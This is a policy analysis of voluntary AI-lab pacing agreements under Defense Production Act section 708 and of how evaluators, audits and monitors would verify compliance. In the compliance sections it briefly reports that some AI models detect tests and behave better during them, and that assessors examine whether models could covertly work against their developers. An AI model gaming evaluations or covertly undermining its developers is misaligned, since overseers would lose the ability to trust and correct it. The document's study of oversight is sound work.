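Presidents have mostly used the Act to increase the supply of goods such as vaccines, minerals or ships. Section 708's heading still refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply", and FEMA's rules still describe that as a purpose of voluntary agreements. A plaintiff would argue that a promise to hold back a product is the opposite of what Congress intended.

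The statute's wording favours the labs. Until 2009, section 708 allowed agreements for preparedness programmes and for expanding supply beyond essential civilian needs. Congress then replaced that language with the simpler aim of helping to "provide for the national defense". It kept the requirement that the Attorney General look for a less anticompetitive agreement, so it evidently expected some agreements to reduce competition. A heading cannot override clear text, but a sponsor should ask FEMA to correct its rules first, because a lab's defence depends on having complied with them.

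The labs also have an old precedent for restraint. From March 1951 to May 1952, during the Korean War, banks and insurers took part in a Voluntary Credit Restraint Program under section 708. They agreed to refuse loans that would feed inflation, and committees of lenders advised on doubtful cases. Congress prohibited new credit agreements of this kind after June 1952 and lifted the prohibition in 1969. The precedent helps the labs because competitors agreed to sell less of their own product for the sake of national defence. But the Act then included powers to control credit, so restraint was among its stated purposes. Today it includes no power to slow technology.

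Section 708 could probably support the milder version of agreement D, because each lab would be holding back a model that might otherwise attack the infrastructure the Act protects. A six-month pause under agreement E would be harder to justify unless the government could identify a specific danger that safeguards on individual models could not contain. An open-ended cap on computing power would probably fail at the Attorney General's finding, before any judge considered it.

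### A timetable for agreement D

The sponsor would need two documents, a voluntary agreement and a plan of action. The agreement would state its purpose, such as protecting critical infrastructure from AI that can hack without human help, and set up a committee under the sponsor. The plan would name the test, the pass mark and the auditor. It would also define "hold back", because a lab that stops selling a model might keep using it internally, and set a maximum delay before the sponsor must review the case.

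The timetable below assumes that the president signs a finding on 4 January 2027, that the Commerce Department sponsors the agreement under FEMA's existing rules, and that nobody causes serious delay.

| Step | Days after the finding | Date in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and delegation | 0 | 4 January |
| Proposal, consultation and the Attorney General's approval to begin | 21 | 25 January |
| Public notice and first meeting | 35 | 8 February |
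| Two more meetings, written comments and a final draft | 70 | 15 March |
| Certification and the Attorney General's finding on the agreement | 105 | 19 April |
| The same approvals for the plan of action | 135 | 19 May |

The waiting periods before the first meeting are only ten days for consultation and seven for public notice. Drafting and persuading three agencies take most of the time, and this timetable is optimistic about both. At FEMA's pace in 2020, the agreement would take effect on 27 May and the first plan would follow in mid-September, just after the twelve months in which Amodei fears a serious accident.

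The finding can also take a long time. The president signed the one for the munitions agreement in June, and CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* quotes a Pentagon official who had been working since about September to launch the agreement. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* also describes the effort as taking nine months. Writing new rules would add time. President Trump told the Energy Department in May 2025 to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear fuel companies, and the department published its rules in late August. The department's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* made them effective 30 days after publication.

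A mediator can shorten the wait by preparing before the finding. Independent experts can write the safety test, and the labs can try it on released models under agreement B, which needs no special protection. The sponsor can then discuss the agreement and the plan of action at the same meetings. The labs should not negotiate the delay itself in advance, because the defence covers only talks the president has initiated.

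The statute also has an emergency route. If an event damages or destroys critical infrastructure, the president can personally determine that a specific agreement is necessary. The president's delegate can then skip prior consultation with the antitrust agencies, and the president can publish the usual notices as soon as practicable. The Attorney General must still make the finding on less anticompetitive alternatives. This route could save several weeks after an AI agent disabled a power grid, but a sponsor trying to prevent the first such attack could not use it.

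### If the president will not act

Nobody outside the executive branch can start a section 708 agreement. The president "may" consult companies once he has made the finding, so a court could hardly order him to. A 2012 executive order already delegates his section 708 powers to the heads of several departments, and one of them could try to start an agreement without a new order. But the president could revoke the delegation or dismiss the official, and the Attorney General, whose approval the sponsor needs, also answers to him.

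President Trump used section 708 for nuclear fuel in 2025 and munitions in 2026, so he has no objection to the provision itself. An official seeking his signature would do better to ask for protection against AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure than for slower development of frontier AI. The request would have to be honest. The labs' defence covers only what the agreement permits, so a text the president accepted as a cybersecurity measure would not protect a general slowdown.

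If the president refuses, the labs can still share warnings and run joint tests under existing law, and a mediator can keep the sponsor's proposal ready in case he changes his mind or his successor agrees. S. 5105 would give the labs another route because it does not require the president's consent.

A president who signs can change his mind, and the labs could lose their defence on the day the sponsor ends the agreement. The plan of action should therefore state that each lab will decide alone after that whether to keep holding back a model that failed.

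## Checking that the agreement is kept

After the labs sign an agreement, the mediator has to check whether any lab is secretly breaking it and whether the labs, even if they all keep it, are using their contact with each other to agree on something else, such as prices. These two checks need different evidence and different people.

### Catching a broken promise

Under agreement D, the capability checkpoint, someone has to check whether each lab tests every model the agreement covers, what the models score, and whether the lab releases a failed model or keeps using it internally. The checkers should be engineers who can read test logs and don't work for any of the labs.

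How often inspectors should look depends on how quickly a lab can gain from cheating. In the earlier example, honest pacing was better only if a cheating lab faced more than a 40% chance of being caught in time. If each inspection independently has a 10% chance of finding a breach, five inspections have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵). Weekly inspections would reach that figure in five weeks, but quarterly ones would take fifteen months, and by then the lab could have released its model. Repetition helps much less if a lab hides the evidence the same way each time, so inspectors should vary what they examine.

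A lab that appears to have broken the agreement should get a few days to explain, because some breaches will be mistakes. After that, the mediator tells the other labs, and the government can withdraw the offender's legal protection. Releasing the other labs from their promises is a stronger penalty, but it is dangerous because it could put several failed models on the market at once.

### Catching cooperation that spreads

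An engineer reading test logs would not notice if four labs raised their prices in the same week, so the mediator should have a lawyer or economist compare the labs' prices, release dates and refusals to serve customers every quarter. This person should also read the minutes after each meeting and ask which companies wanted to join but could not. Similar prices are weak evidence of collusion, because competitors watch each other, but they are a reason to ask for the labs' messages. If the messages show a side agreement, the mediator should suspend the talks and inform the Justice Department and the FTC, because the labs' legal protection would not cover that agreement.

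The first check can make side agreements easier. The American Conservative notes that railway companies once lobbied for published freight rates, which stopped members of their cartel from secretly undercutting one another. Labs that could read each other's training records could enforce a side agreement in a similar way, so inspectors should tell each lab only whether the others have complied.

Inspectors can also carry secrets from one lab to another. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, proposed precautions include having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. METR, a Californian non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, uses a milder method with six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved get the details of an unreleased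 model, and they refer to it by a codename. Separate teams for each lab would leak less, but they would all have to use the same test and report form for the mediator to compare their results.

### The carmakers' braking pledge

The cheapest check is to have companies report on themselves, and carmakers that sell in the United States have shown that this can work. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In September 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' body, challenged carmakers to make it standard. Ten companies agreed at once. By March 2016, 20 companies with more than 99% of the US market had agreed, according to NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of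 20 automakers* (2016).

The companies promised to fit the system to at least 95% of their cars and light trucks, up to 8,500 pounds, in the production year from September 2022 to August 2023. NHTSA put their written commitments in a public docket. Each company reported its figures every year, and Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, helped monitor progress.

| Production year to August | What the carmakers reported |
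|---|---|
| 2017 | Four fitted the system to more than half their vehicles |
| 2018 | Ten did so |
| 2019 | Four had met the 95% target |
| 2020 | Ten had met it, but five were still below half |
| 2021 | Twelve had met it |
| 2022 | Fifteen had met it |
| 2023 | All 20 had met it |

IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) shows some weaknesses in these figures. The companies counted their own vehicles and could leave out those with manual gearboxes. They did not have to report again after meeting the target, so some of the 2023 figures were old. They also vouched for the brakes' performance, and the standard was low. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in either the 12 mph or the 25 mph test, or by at least 5 mph in both.

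It is less certain that the pledge sped up adoption. NHTSA predicted in 2016 that the pledge would make the brakes standard three years sooner than regulation could, though Carrier Management (2016) reports that the agency's head put the gain at two years. In 2019, with 12 companies above 75%, his acting successor said that the figures confirmed the prediction (Insurance Journal, 2019). But NHTSA had brokered the pledge, and it was comparing the pledge with a slower regulation. There appears to be no independent study of what carmakers would have done without either the pledge or a regulation.

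The companies' own figures suggest that the deadline mattered, at least for the slower companies. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz met the target about five years early and probably needed no pledge. General Motors, Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover were all at 70% to 75% a year before the deadline and at 96% or more when it arrived. General Motors had meanwhile fitted the system to only 6% of its heavier trucks, which had a later deadline, although heavy trucks differ from cars in other ways too.

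The pledge may also have had a drawback. PBS's *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016) notes that some safety advocates had petitioned for a mandatory rule instead. The rule that NHTSA eventually proposed in May 2023 would require a car to avoid hitting another vehicle altogether at up to 50 mph. The carmakers followed a much weaker standard, although they acted sooner than the proposed rule would have required, since its four-year grace period meant it could not have taken effect before 2027.

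### Why training is harder to count

A promise about training practices is harder to check than a promise to install automatic brakes, because there is no single feature to look for. A lab that promises to "test thoroughly before further training" can get around it by running a shorter test, dividing one training run into two, or giving a model a new name. Anyone who doubts a carmaker can buy the car and drive it at a foam target, but outsiders can't count on being able to buy an AI model, because the lab may never release it.

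The tests are also less reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that tests are even less accurate for groups of agents than for single models. Some AI models can also detect a test and behave better during it, which a braking system cannot do.

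Computing power is the easiest part of training to count. A lab with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day. It would reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so a quarterly check would be too slow. The inspector would also need the lab's records to distinguish training from answering customers' questions.

### Scorecards, audits and government tests

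Published scorecards let outsiders compare companies without inside access. But they measure what a company has disclosed better than what it has done, as the scoring of the 2023 White House commitments showed. They also often rely on self-reporting. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, collected survey answers in which OpenAI described its own use of outside testers. Scorecards suit promises to publish something, because outsiders can easily see when a publication is missing.

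In a third-party audit, outsiders examine evidence that the public cannot see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Current practice is mostly closer to the lowest level. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The Frontier Model Forum adds that few organisations can do the work and that their results are hard to compare without common standards.

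The closest precedent for a mediator is the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, during the same month. METR sent each company a private report. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published but could not edit its conclusions. They could repeat the assessment every quarter, though a company might still break a promise between assessments.

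Government inspectors could in principle demand what private auditors must request, but at present they request it too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with CAISI and the British AI Security Institute as voluntary.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

An embedded evaluator stays inside the company, so there are no gaps between visits. Amodei wants such evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they will follow the decisions behind each model and speak directly to employees. An evaluator could therefore learn about an undeclared training run through casual conversation with staff.

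On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators may see or how they report it. The arrangement is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks.

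OpenAI had already tried a short outside review. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers were not free to say where.

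On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out in detail:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.
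- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models do what their developers intend.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These terms fall well short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them is responsible for checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors' staff and chooses which employees they may interview. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined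 to confirm something.

These are useful research projects, but they would probably not reveal a breach of agreement E. METR will examine one training run that OpenAI has already identified, and a lab that wanted to cheat would use a different run.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He thinks private evaluators will end up more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

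The investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face supports part of his argument. METR and Redwood had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings. But they also acknowledged that they wrote and redacted the report partly with a concern that it could deter developers from inviting evaluators after future accidents. Bank supervisors don't have to weigh that risk, because they don't need an invitation to inspect a bank.

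Such monitoring can sometimes work without government force, although Karpf writes that it doesn't. The carmakers reported honestly enough for their pledge, which gave them little reason to cheat. A pause would give the labs a strong reason to cheat, so the comparison with banks matters most for agreement E.

A mediator can help enforce the agreement without a new regulator. The government can make evaluators' access a condition of legal protection, so that a lab that expels its evaluator loses its antitrust defence. Under section 708, the sponsor could write this condition into the plan of action and would receive the participants' records anyway. The agreement should also require any lab that ends or narrows an evaluator's access to announce it within a day.

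States have stronger powers. When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments about safety decisions such as how to test and supervise unreleased models, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). In November California's attorney general sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would have independent experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks work. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the act would create a market for these experts.

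### Who pays the evaluators and who edits them

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture has other business with Anthropic, including a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that on the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition.

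METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier companies' employees, though it uses a lot of free model access. Critics still question its independence. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, especially given the difference in pay. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that will eventually apply for one.

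The labs could instead pay into a fund from which the mediator hires evaluators and assigns them to labs. If each of the four labs paid $25 million a year, the fund would have $100 million, more than six times CAISI's estimated budget. Evaluators would then have less reason to please the lab they were examining, and banning them from working for it for two years afterwards would make the prospect of a job there less likely to influence them.

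The other dispute is over what evaluators may publish. Reuters reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, though both had endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic has since said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it may approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says that it removes only confidential information and that evaluators may disclose major redactions.

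A mediator can avoid much of this argument, because the other labs don't need a full public report to decide whether to keep pacing. The evaluator could send the unredacted report to the mediator and publish only whether the lab complied, with a sentence on anything the evaluator could not check. The lab would have no right to alter the report or the published statement.

### The least intrusive check for each agreement

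Embedded evaluators are expensive and learn many commercial secrets, so a mediator should use them only where a simpler check would miss a breach. In agreement B, for example, the labs can mostly check each other, since South will notice if North does not deliver a promised model.

| Agreement | Likely breach | Least intrusive check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Threat and incident data | A lab conceals an incident | An auditor compares the lab's incident log with the warnings it sent, twice a year |
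| B. Joint safety testing | A lab withholds a model or its results | Each lab confirms to the mediator what it received after every round |
| C. Common safety standard | A lab claims to follow the standard but skips a test | The lab publishes its results in a common format at each release |
| D. Capability checkpoints | A lab releases or internally uses a model that failed | An outside auditor runs the test before release and inspects records of internal use every month |
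| E. Cap on training compute, or a pause | A lab trains in secret | Embedded evaluators at every lab compare chip records with declared work every week |

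## Winning and keeping political support

Officials who dislike an agreement between AI labs can withdraw a letter, end a section 708 agreement or open an investigation, so a mediator needs political support for as long as the agreement lasts. Public worry about AI helps only a little. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But people who think so can still object to companies jointly setting the pace, and politicians in both parties do.

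### Opposition in Washington

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, but conceded that "we can put guardrails". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The June export controls showed that the government does have power over them, but that power doesn't assure North of what South will do.

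Trump partly shifted his position on 29 September, when he signed an accord with six companies that left open the possibility of turning its voluntary steps into law. He praised the companies for "self-policing", but Rugaber and colleagues report that he also promised that day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. He therefore seems willing to support voluntary safety work by the companies, but not a limit on what they build. A mediator could honestly describe agreements A to C (the warnings, joint tests and voluntary standards) as self-policing. Agreement D would be harder to present that way, and agreement E (the compute cap or pause) plainly conflicts with his promise.

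David Sacks, who co-chairs a council of scientific advisers to the president, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they had a selfish reason, because they could face huge claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks is right that a lab is free to slow down alone, as Anthropic did this autumn, but his advice doesn't help a lab that would slow down only if its rivals did too.

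Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants to make those claims easier to bring. At a hearing on 30 September he said "No to the antitrust exemption" and opposed the companies writing the rules or "colluding any further", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, are backing a bill that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. If a lab had to pay for all the damage its agents did, it would have its own reason to slow down and would not need an agreement to do so.

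Liability works less well for the largest accidents. If a lab worth $100 billion releases an agent that does $400 billion of damage, it goes bankrupt and its victims bear the other $300 billion, so the lab has no financial reason to take that part of the loss into account beforehand. Liability could also make mediation more useful. Like the threat of a new law discussed earlier, a moderate risk of liability would make pacing the better choice for a lab only if its rival paced as well. The labs would then have a reason to cooperate but would still need help trusting each other.

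### The state attorneys general

In late September, 26 attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, wrote to the leaders of Congress. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists their demands:

- federal oversight of safety tests, led by experts
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings
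- company leaders who can make safety decisions without pressure for profit
- international cooperation to pace AI
- no federal law that overrides state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce federal protections

The attorneys general share Amodei's aim, and ABC Color's *Veinticinco estados de EE.UU. instan al Congreso a regular la IA* (2026) reports that they cited his call for a slowdown. But they wrote that they were already working to hold the labs accountable under state law, and a waiver could take away one of their tools. S. 5105 would give the labs a defence against most state antitrust claims and would let only the federal Attorney General ask a court to stop a delay.

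The labs can reply that a nationwide pause is worth little if any one state can undo it. Congress could compromise by confidentially sending the states each notice of a delay and letting them seek the same injunction. The states could no longer claim damages, but they could still stop an agreement that made AI more dangerous.

### A cartel with a good excuse

Critics on the right and the left suspect that the labs would profit from a slowdown even if AI were harmless. On the right, The American Conservative argues that training frontier models costs so much that several labs lose money, and that none can cut its spending without being overtaken unless they all slow down together. On the left, Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, and Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology billionaires can't be trusted to police themselves. Warren wants binding laws, whereas The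 American Conservative expects regulation to help the same large companies, so a mediator is unlikely to satisfy both.

An agreement can serve safety and profit at once, so Amodei's fear of an accident, even if sincere, does not answer the argument. A better answer is to remove the profit. If a six-month pause saves North $2 billion in training costs, the agreement could require North to spend at least that much on safety research during the pause, and an evaluator could check the accounts. This would also help North in court under S. 5105, where a large saving could otherwise count as evidence of a bad motive.

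Smaller companies fear that the leading labs will use safety to keep them out of the market. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called Amodei's plan the latest of several efforts by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules, according to The Indian Express. In August, before the request for a waiver, Sacks similarly accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to win regulation that only it can easily comply with, a strategy known as regulatory capture.

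Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies down while "advantaging" smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Without an exemption, a $10 million audit would cost a company earning $100 million a year 10% of its revenue. The same audit would cost about 0.015% of a year's revenue for a company earning $65 billion, the annual rate Anthropic had reportedly reached in August.

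But an exemption for small companies doesn't prove that the large ones are behaving well. During the Depression, according to The American Conservative, General Electric's president, Gerard Swope, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, and he limited his plan to firms with at least 50 employees. The plan helped inspire the National Recovery Administration, which oversaw the industrial codes of the 1930s.

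Amodei's reply is strongest for a pause that binds only the leaders. Suppose a smaller developer is nine months behind the four labs when they stop for six. If it keeps working at its usual speed, it ends three months behind, and the labs lose most of their lead, which a cartel is unlikely to choose. But such a pause also does less for safety, because the smaller developer may soon build the same dangerous model. If the labs ask the government to restrain that developer too, they make the pause safer but also make Gomez's complaint much more convincing. Any restraint on outsiders should therefore come from Congress, after public debate, and not from the labs' agreement.

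Developers of open-weight models also object that defenders need their products. The American Conservative reports that after the July attack, Hugging Face used GLM, an open model, to analyse what the agents had done, because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked its questions about hacking. If the labs all agreed to restrict hacking abilities, they could leave the next victim with fewer tools. Agreement D should therefore let vetted defenders use a model that the labs withhold from everyone else. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks, but he has not yet shown how a checkpoint would work for a model that anyone can download and alter.

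### What the supporters want in return

Anthropic wants legal protection now and regulation later, so that rivals cannot refuse to slow down. It also has a commercial interest. TheWrap reported in September that the company was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $2 trillion, and an analyst said investors would be paying for its "safety credibility". A slowdown would also lower investors' expectations of how quickly its models must improve.

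OpenAI supports pacing but wants to remain free to organise safety work without the government. Altman said in September that he would delay OpenAI's share sale until at least 2027, citing safety. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said Amodei's direction was correct but the details needed work. His endorsement has required Google to give up little so far, since its parent company had raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion only two months earlier.

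A mediator may find allies below the chief executives. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that the July petition on pacing had senior signatories from Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence as well as the three labs now in talks. Meta's chief executive has played down fears of runaway AI, so engineers at Meta who take those fears seriously could help bring the company into joint testing.

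In Congress, the sponsors of S. 5105 mainly want American labs to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. They might support a delay that helped with this but oppose one meant to give society time to adjust.

Campaigners want much more than a mediator can deliver. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group, Irreplaceable, has launched a campaign with a budget of at least $1 million to halt all frontier development. Such campaigners may see a voluntary agreement as an excuse for Congress to do nothing. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, which suggests a possible compromise. The labs could agree to a limited delay that ends when a federal safety law takes effect, and promise publicly not to cite their agreement as a reason to vote against that law.

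### Would a slowdown give China the lead?

Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both argue that if American labs slow down, Chinese labs will overtake them. Sacks makes the same argument about government testing, saying that China "will not adopt the same constraints". The objection is weak against agreements A to C, which slow nobody down, but serious against a long pause, because Chinese labs would not be parties to the agreement and an American mediator could not inspect or punish them.

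How much of their lead American labs would lose depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how fast Chinese labs move in the meantime. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead and work at half speed for a year. They make six months' progress while Chinese labs make twelve, so the lead shrinks to three months. If export controls on chips slow the Chinese labs to three-quarters speed, they make nine months' progress and the lead shrinks only to six months. If the controls slow them to half speed, the lead doesn't change. A sixty-day halt after a failed test would shorten the lead by two months at most, which makes agreement D much easier to defend than an open-ended cap.

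Amodei has lobbied for such controls, and they have broader support in Congress than an antitrust waiver does. Lau and colleagues report that both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. The administration has been less consistent. It agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. In November, the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. An administration that wants to protect the American lead can restrict China's access to chips instead of opposing every safety delay.

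Export controls have weaknesses too. They don't affect chips already in China, and smugglers can evade them, whereas a pause delays American labs from the first day. TheWrap considers the two countries about level, and if so, even a short pause could put American labs behind. Controls may also make China less willing to join the international agreement that Amodei wants as his third step, although American negotiators could offer to relax them. Critics who already suspect a cartel see controls as another way to exclude competitors, since cheap Chinese models compete with Anthropic's.

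Kahn also replies to Sacks that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material strictly. The labelling example is weak because labelling rules do not slow training. The Cold War example is better because it shows that a country can regulate a dangerous technology without losing a contest over it. However, the government controlled nuclear weapons itself and did not have to ask competing companies to hold back.

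The labs could address the China objection in their agreement, for example by capping any delay at 90 days and reviewing it early if an independent assessor found that the best Chinese models had come within three months of the best American ones. The labs and the government would need to choose the assessor and the tests beforehand, because a lab that wanted to resume training would have an incentive to exaggerate Chinese progress.

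### The California carmakers' agreement of 2019

Support from one government agency does not protect companies from another that opposes their agreement. In July 2019 the carmakers Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to follow emission standards stricter than those the Trump administration was preparing. Within weeks the Justice Department was investigating them under antitrust law.

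The fullest account of how the investigation began is *Testimony of John W. Elias* (Elias, 2020), which a career antitrust prosecutor gave to a House committee under subpoena. Trump criticised the carmakers' deal with California on Twitter on 21 August. Elias testified that on 22 August political appointees in the Antitrust Division told staff to open an investigation that day, before anyone had contacted California or fully examined the public record. The enforcement lawyers who inherited the case doubted its legal basis and asked for more time, but the head of the division wrote to the carmakers anyway. Fortune (2019) reported that the Transportation Department and the Environmental Protection Agency sent a letter of their own in early September, which meant three federal agencies were challenging the deal.

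The antitrust theory required an agreement among the carmakers. In October each company said it had made its own agreement with California and that there was no group agreement, and on 8 November the division obtained sworn statements confirming this. Elias says a colleague expected the case to close by Thanksgiving, but political appointees had staff examine California's plan to buy state vehicles only from companies that complied. The state bought fewer than 2,700 vehicles a year. The department closed the case in February 2020 without finding a violation, according to the Associated Press' *Administration ends antitrust probe of 4 automakers, Calif*. California completed its agreements with the four companies, and with Volvo, that August.

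The department denied any political motive. Its spokeswoman, quoted in Nixon Peabody (2020), said the department "strongly disagrees" with Elias's account. The division wrote that it acted on the facts and the law "without improper political considerations", in an answer that Whitehouse (2020), a Democratic senator, attached to his letter to the department's inspector general. The department also pointed to a one-page summary of the deal containing the words "we all agree", which gave it some reason to ask questions. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it. The motive hardly mattered to the carmakers, who had to answer subpoenas either way.

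AI labs could easily face a government divided in the same way. CAISI might invite them to agree on a checkpoint while the Justice Department objected, or the Pentagon might treat the checkpoint as tampering with a product it buys, as it treated Anthropic's training. The labs would have less protection than the carmakers in two ways.

Courts exempt conduct from federal antitrust law if a state has clearly authorised it and actively supervises it. An invitation from a federal agency such as CAISI does not give companies similar immunity. A state could offer to mediate instead, but it would probably need a new law that expressly authorised joint delays, and Congress could override that law.

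Second, each carmaker could keep its promise to California regardless of what the others did, whereas a lab that will pause only if its rivals pause cannot swear that it acted alone.

The labs can still reduce the risk. They should ask the mediator to get the Justice Department's position in writing before they sign anything, and they should send the final text to both antitrust agencies on the day they sign. Each lab should be ready to produce the record of its own reasons within days. The labs should use phrases such as "we all agree" only in a document that has legal protection.

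Help from Congress may come too late. Whitehouse sent the head of the division written questions after a hearing in September 2019 and received no answers until the following May, three months after the case had closed. He got them only after threatening to block legislation the division wanted.

### What the 2026 midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The new Congress will probably want to legislate on AI, but Trump can veto any bill it passes.

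Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everybody votes. Even if every Democrat supported an antitrust waiver, which many would not, its sponsors would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. According to the Associated Press, the leading proposals are for safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, with no consensus yet on which could pass. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would reduce the need for a voluntary pause, but it would give more power to the department behind June's export controls.

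A waiver still has some advantages. George Whitesides, who led the House version of S. 5105, co-chairs a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the threat of a veto favours light regulation. The sharing clause of S. 5105 counts as light regulation, since it forces nobody to do anything. The bill's sponsors could pass that clause first and leave joint delays for later, but the labs would have no statutory protection for a pause until a second bill passed.

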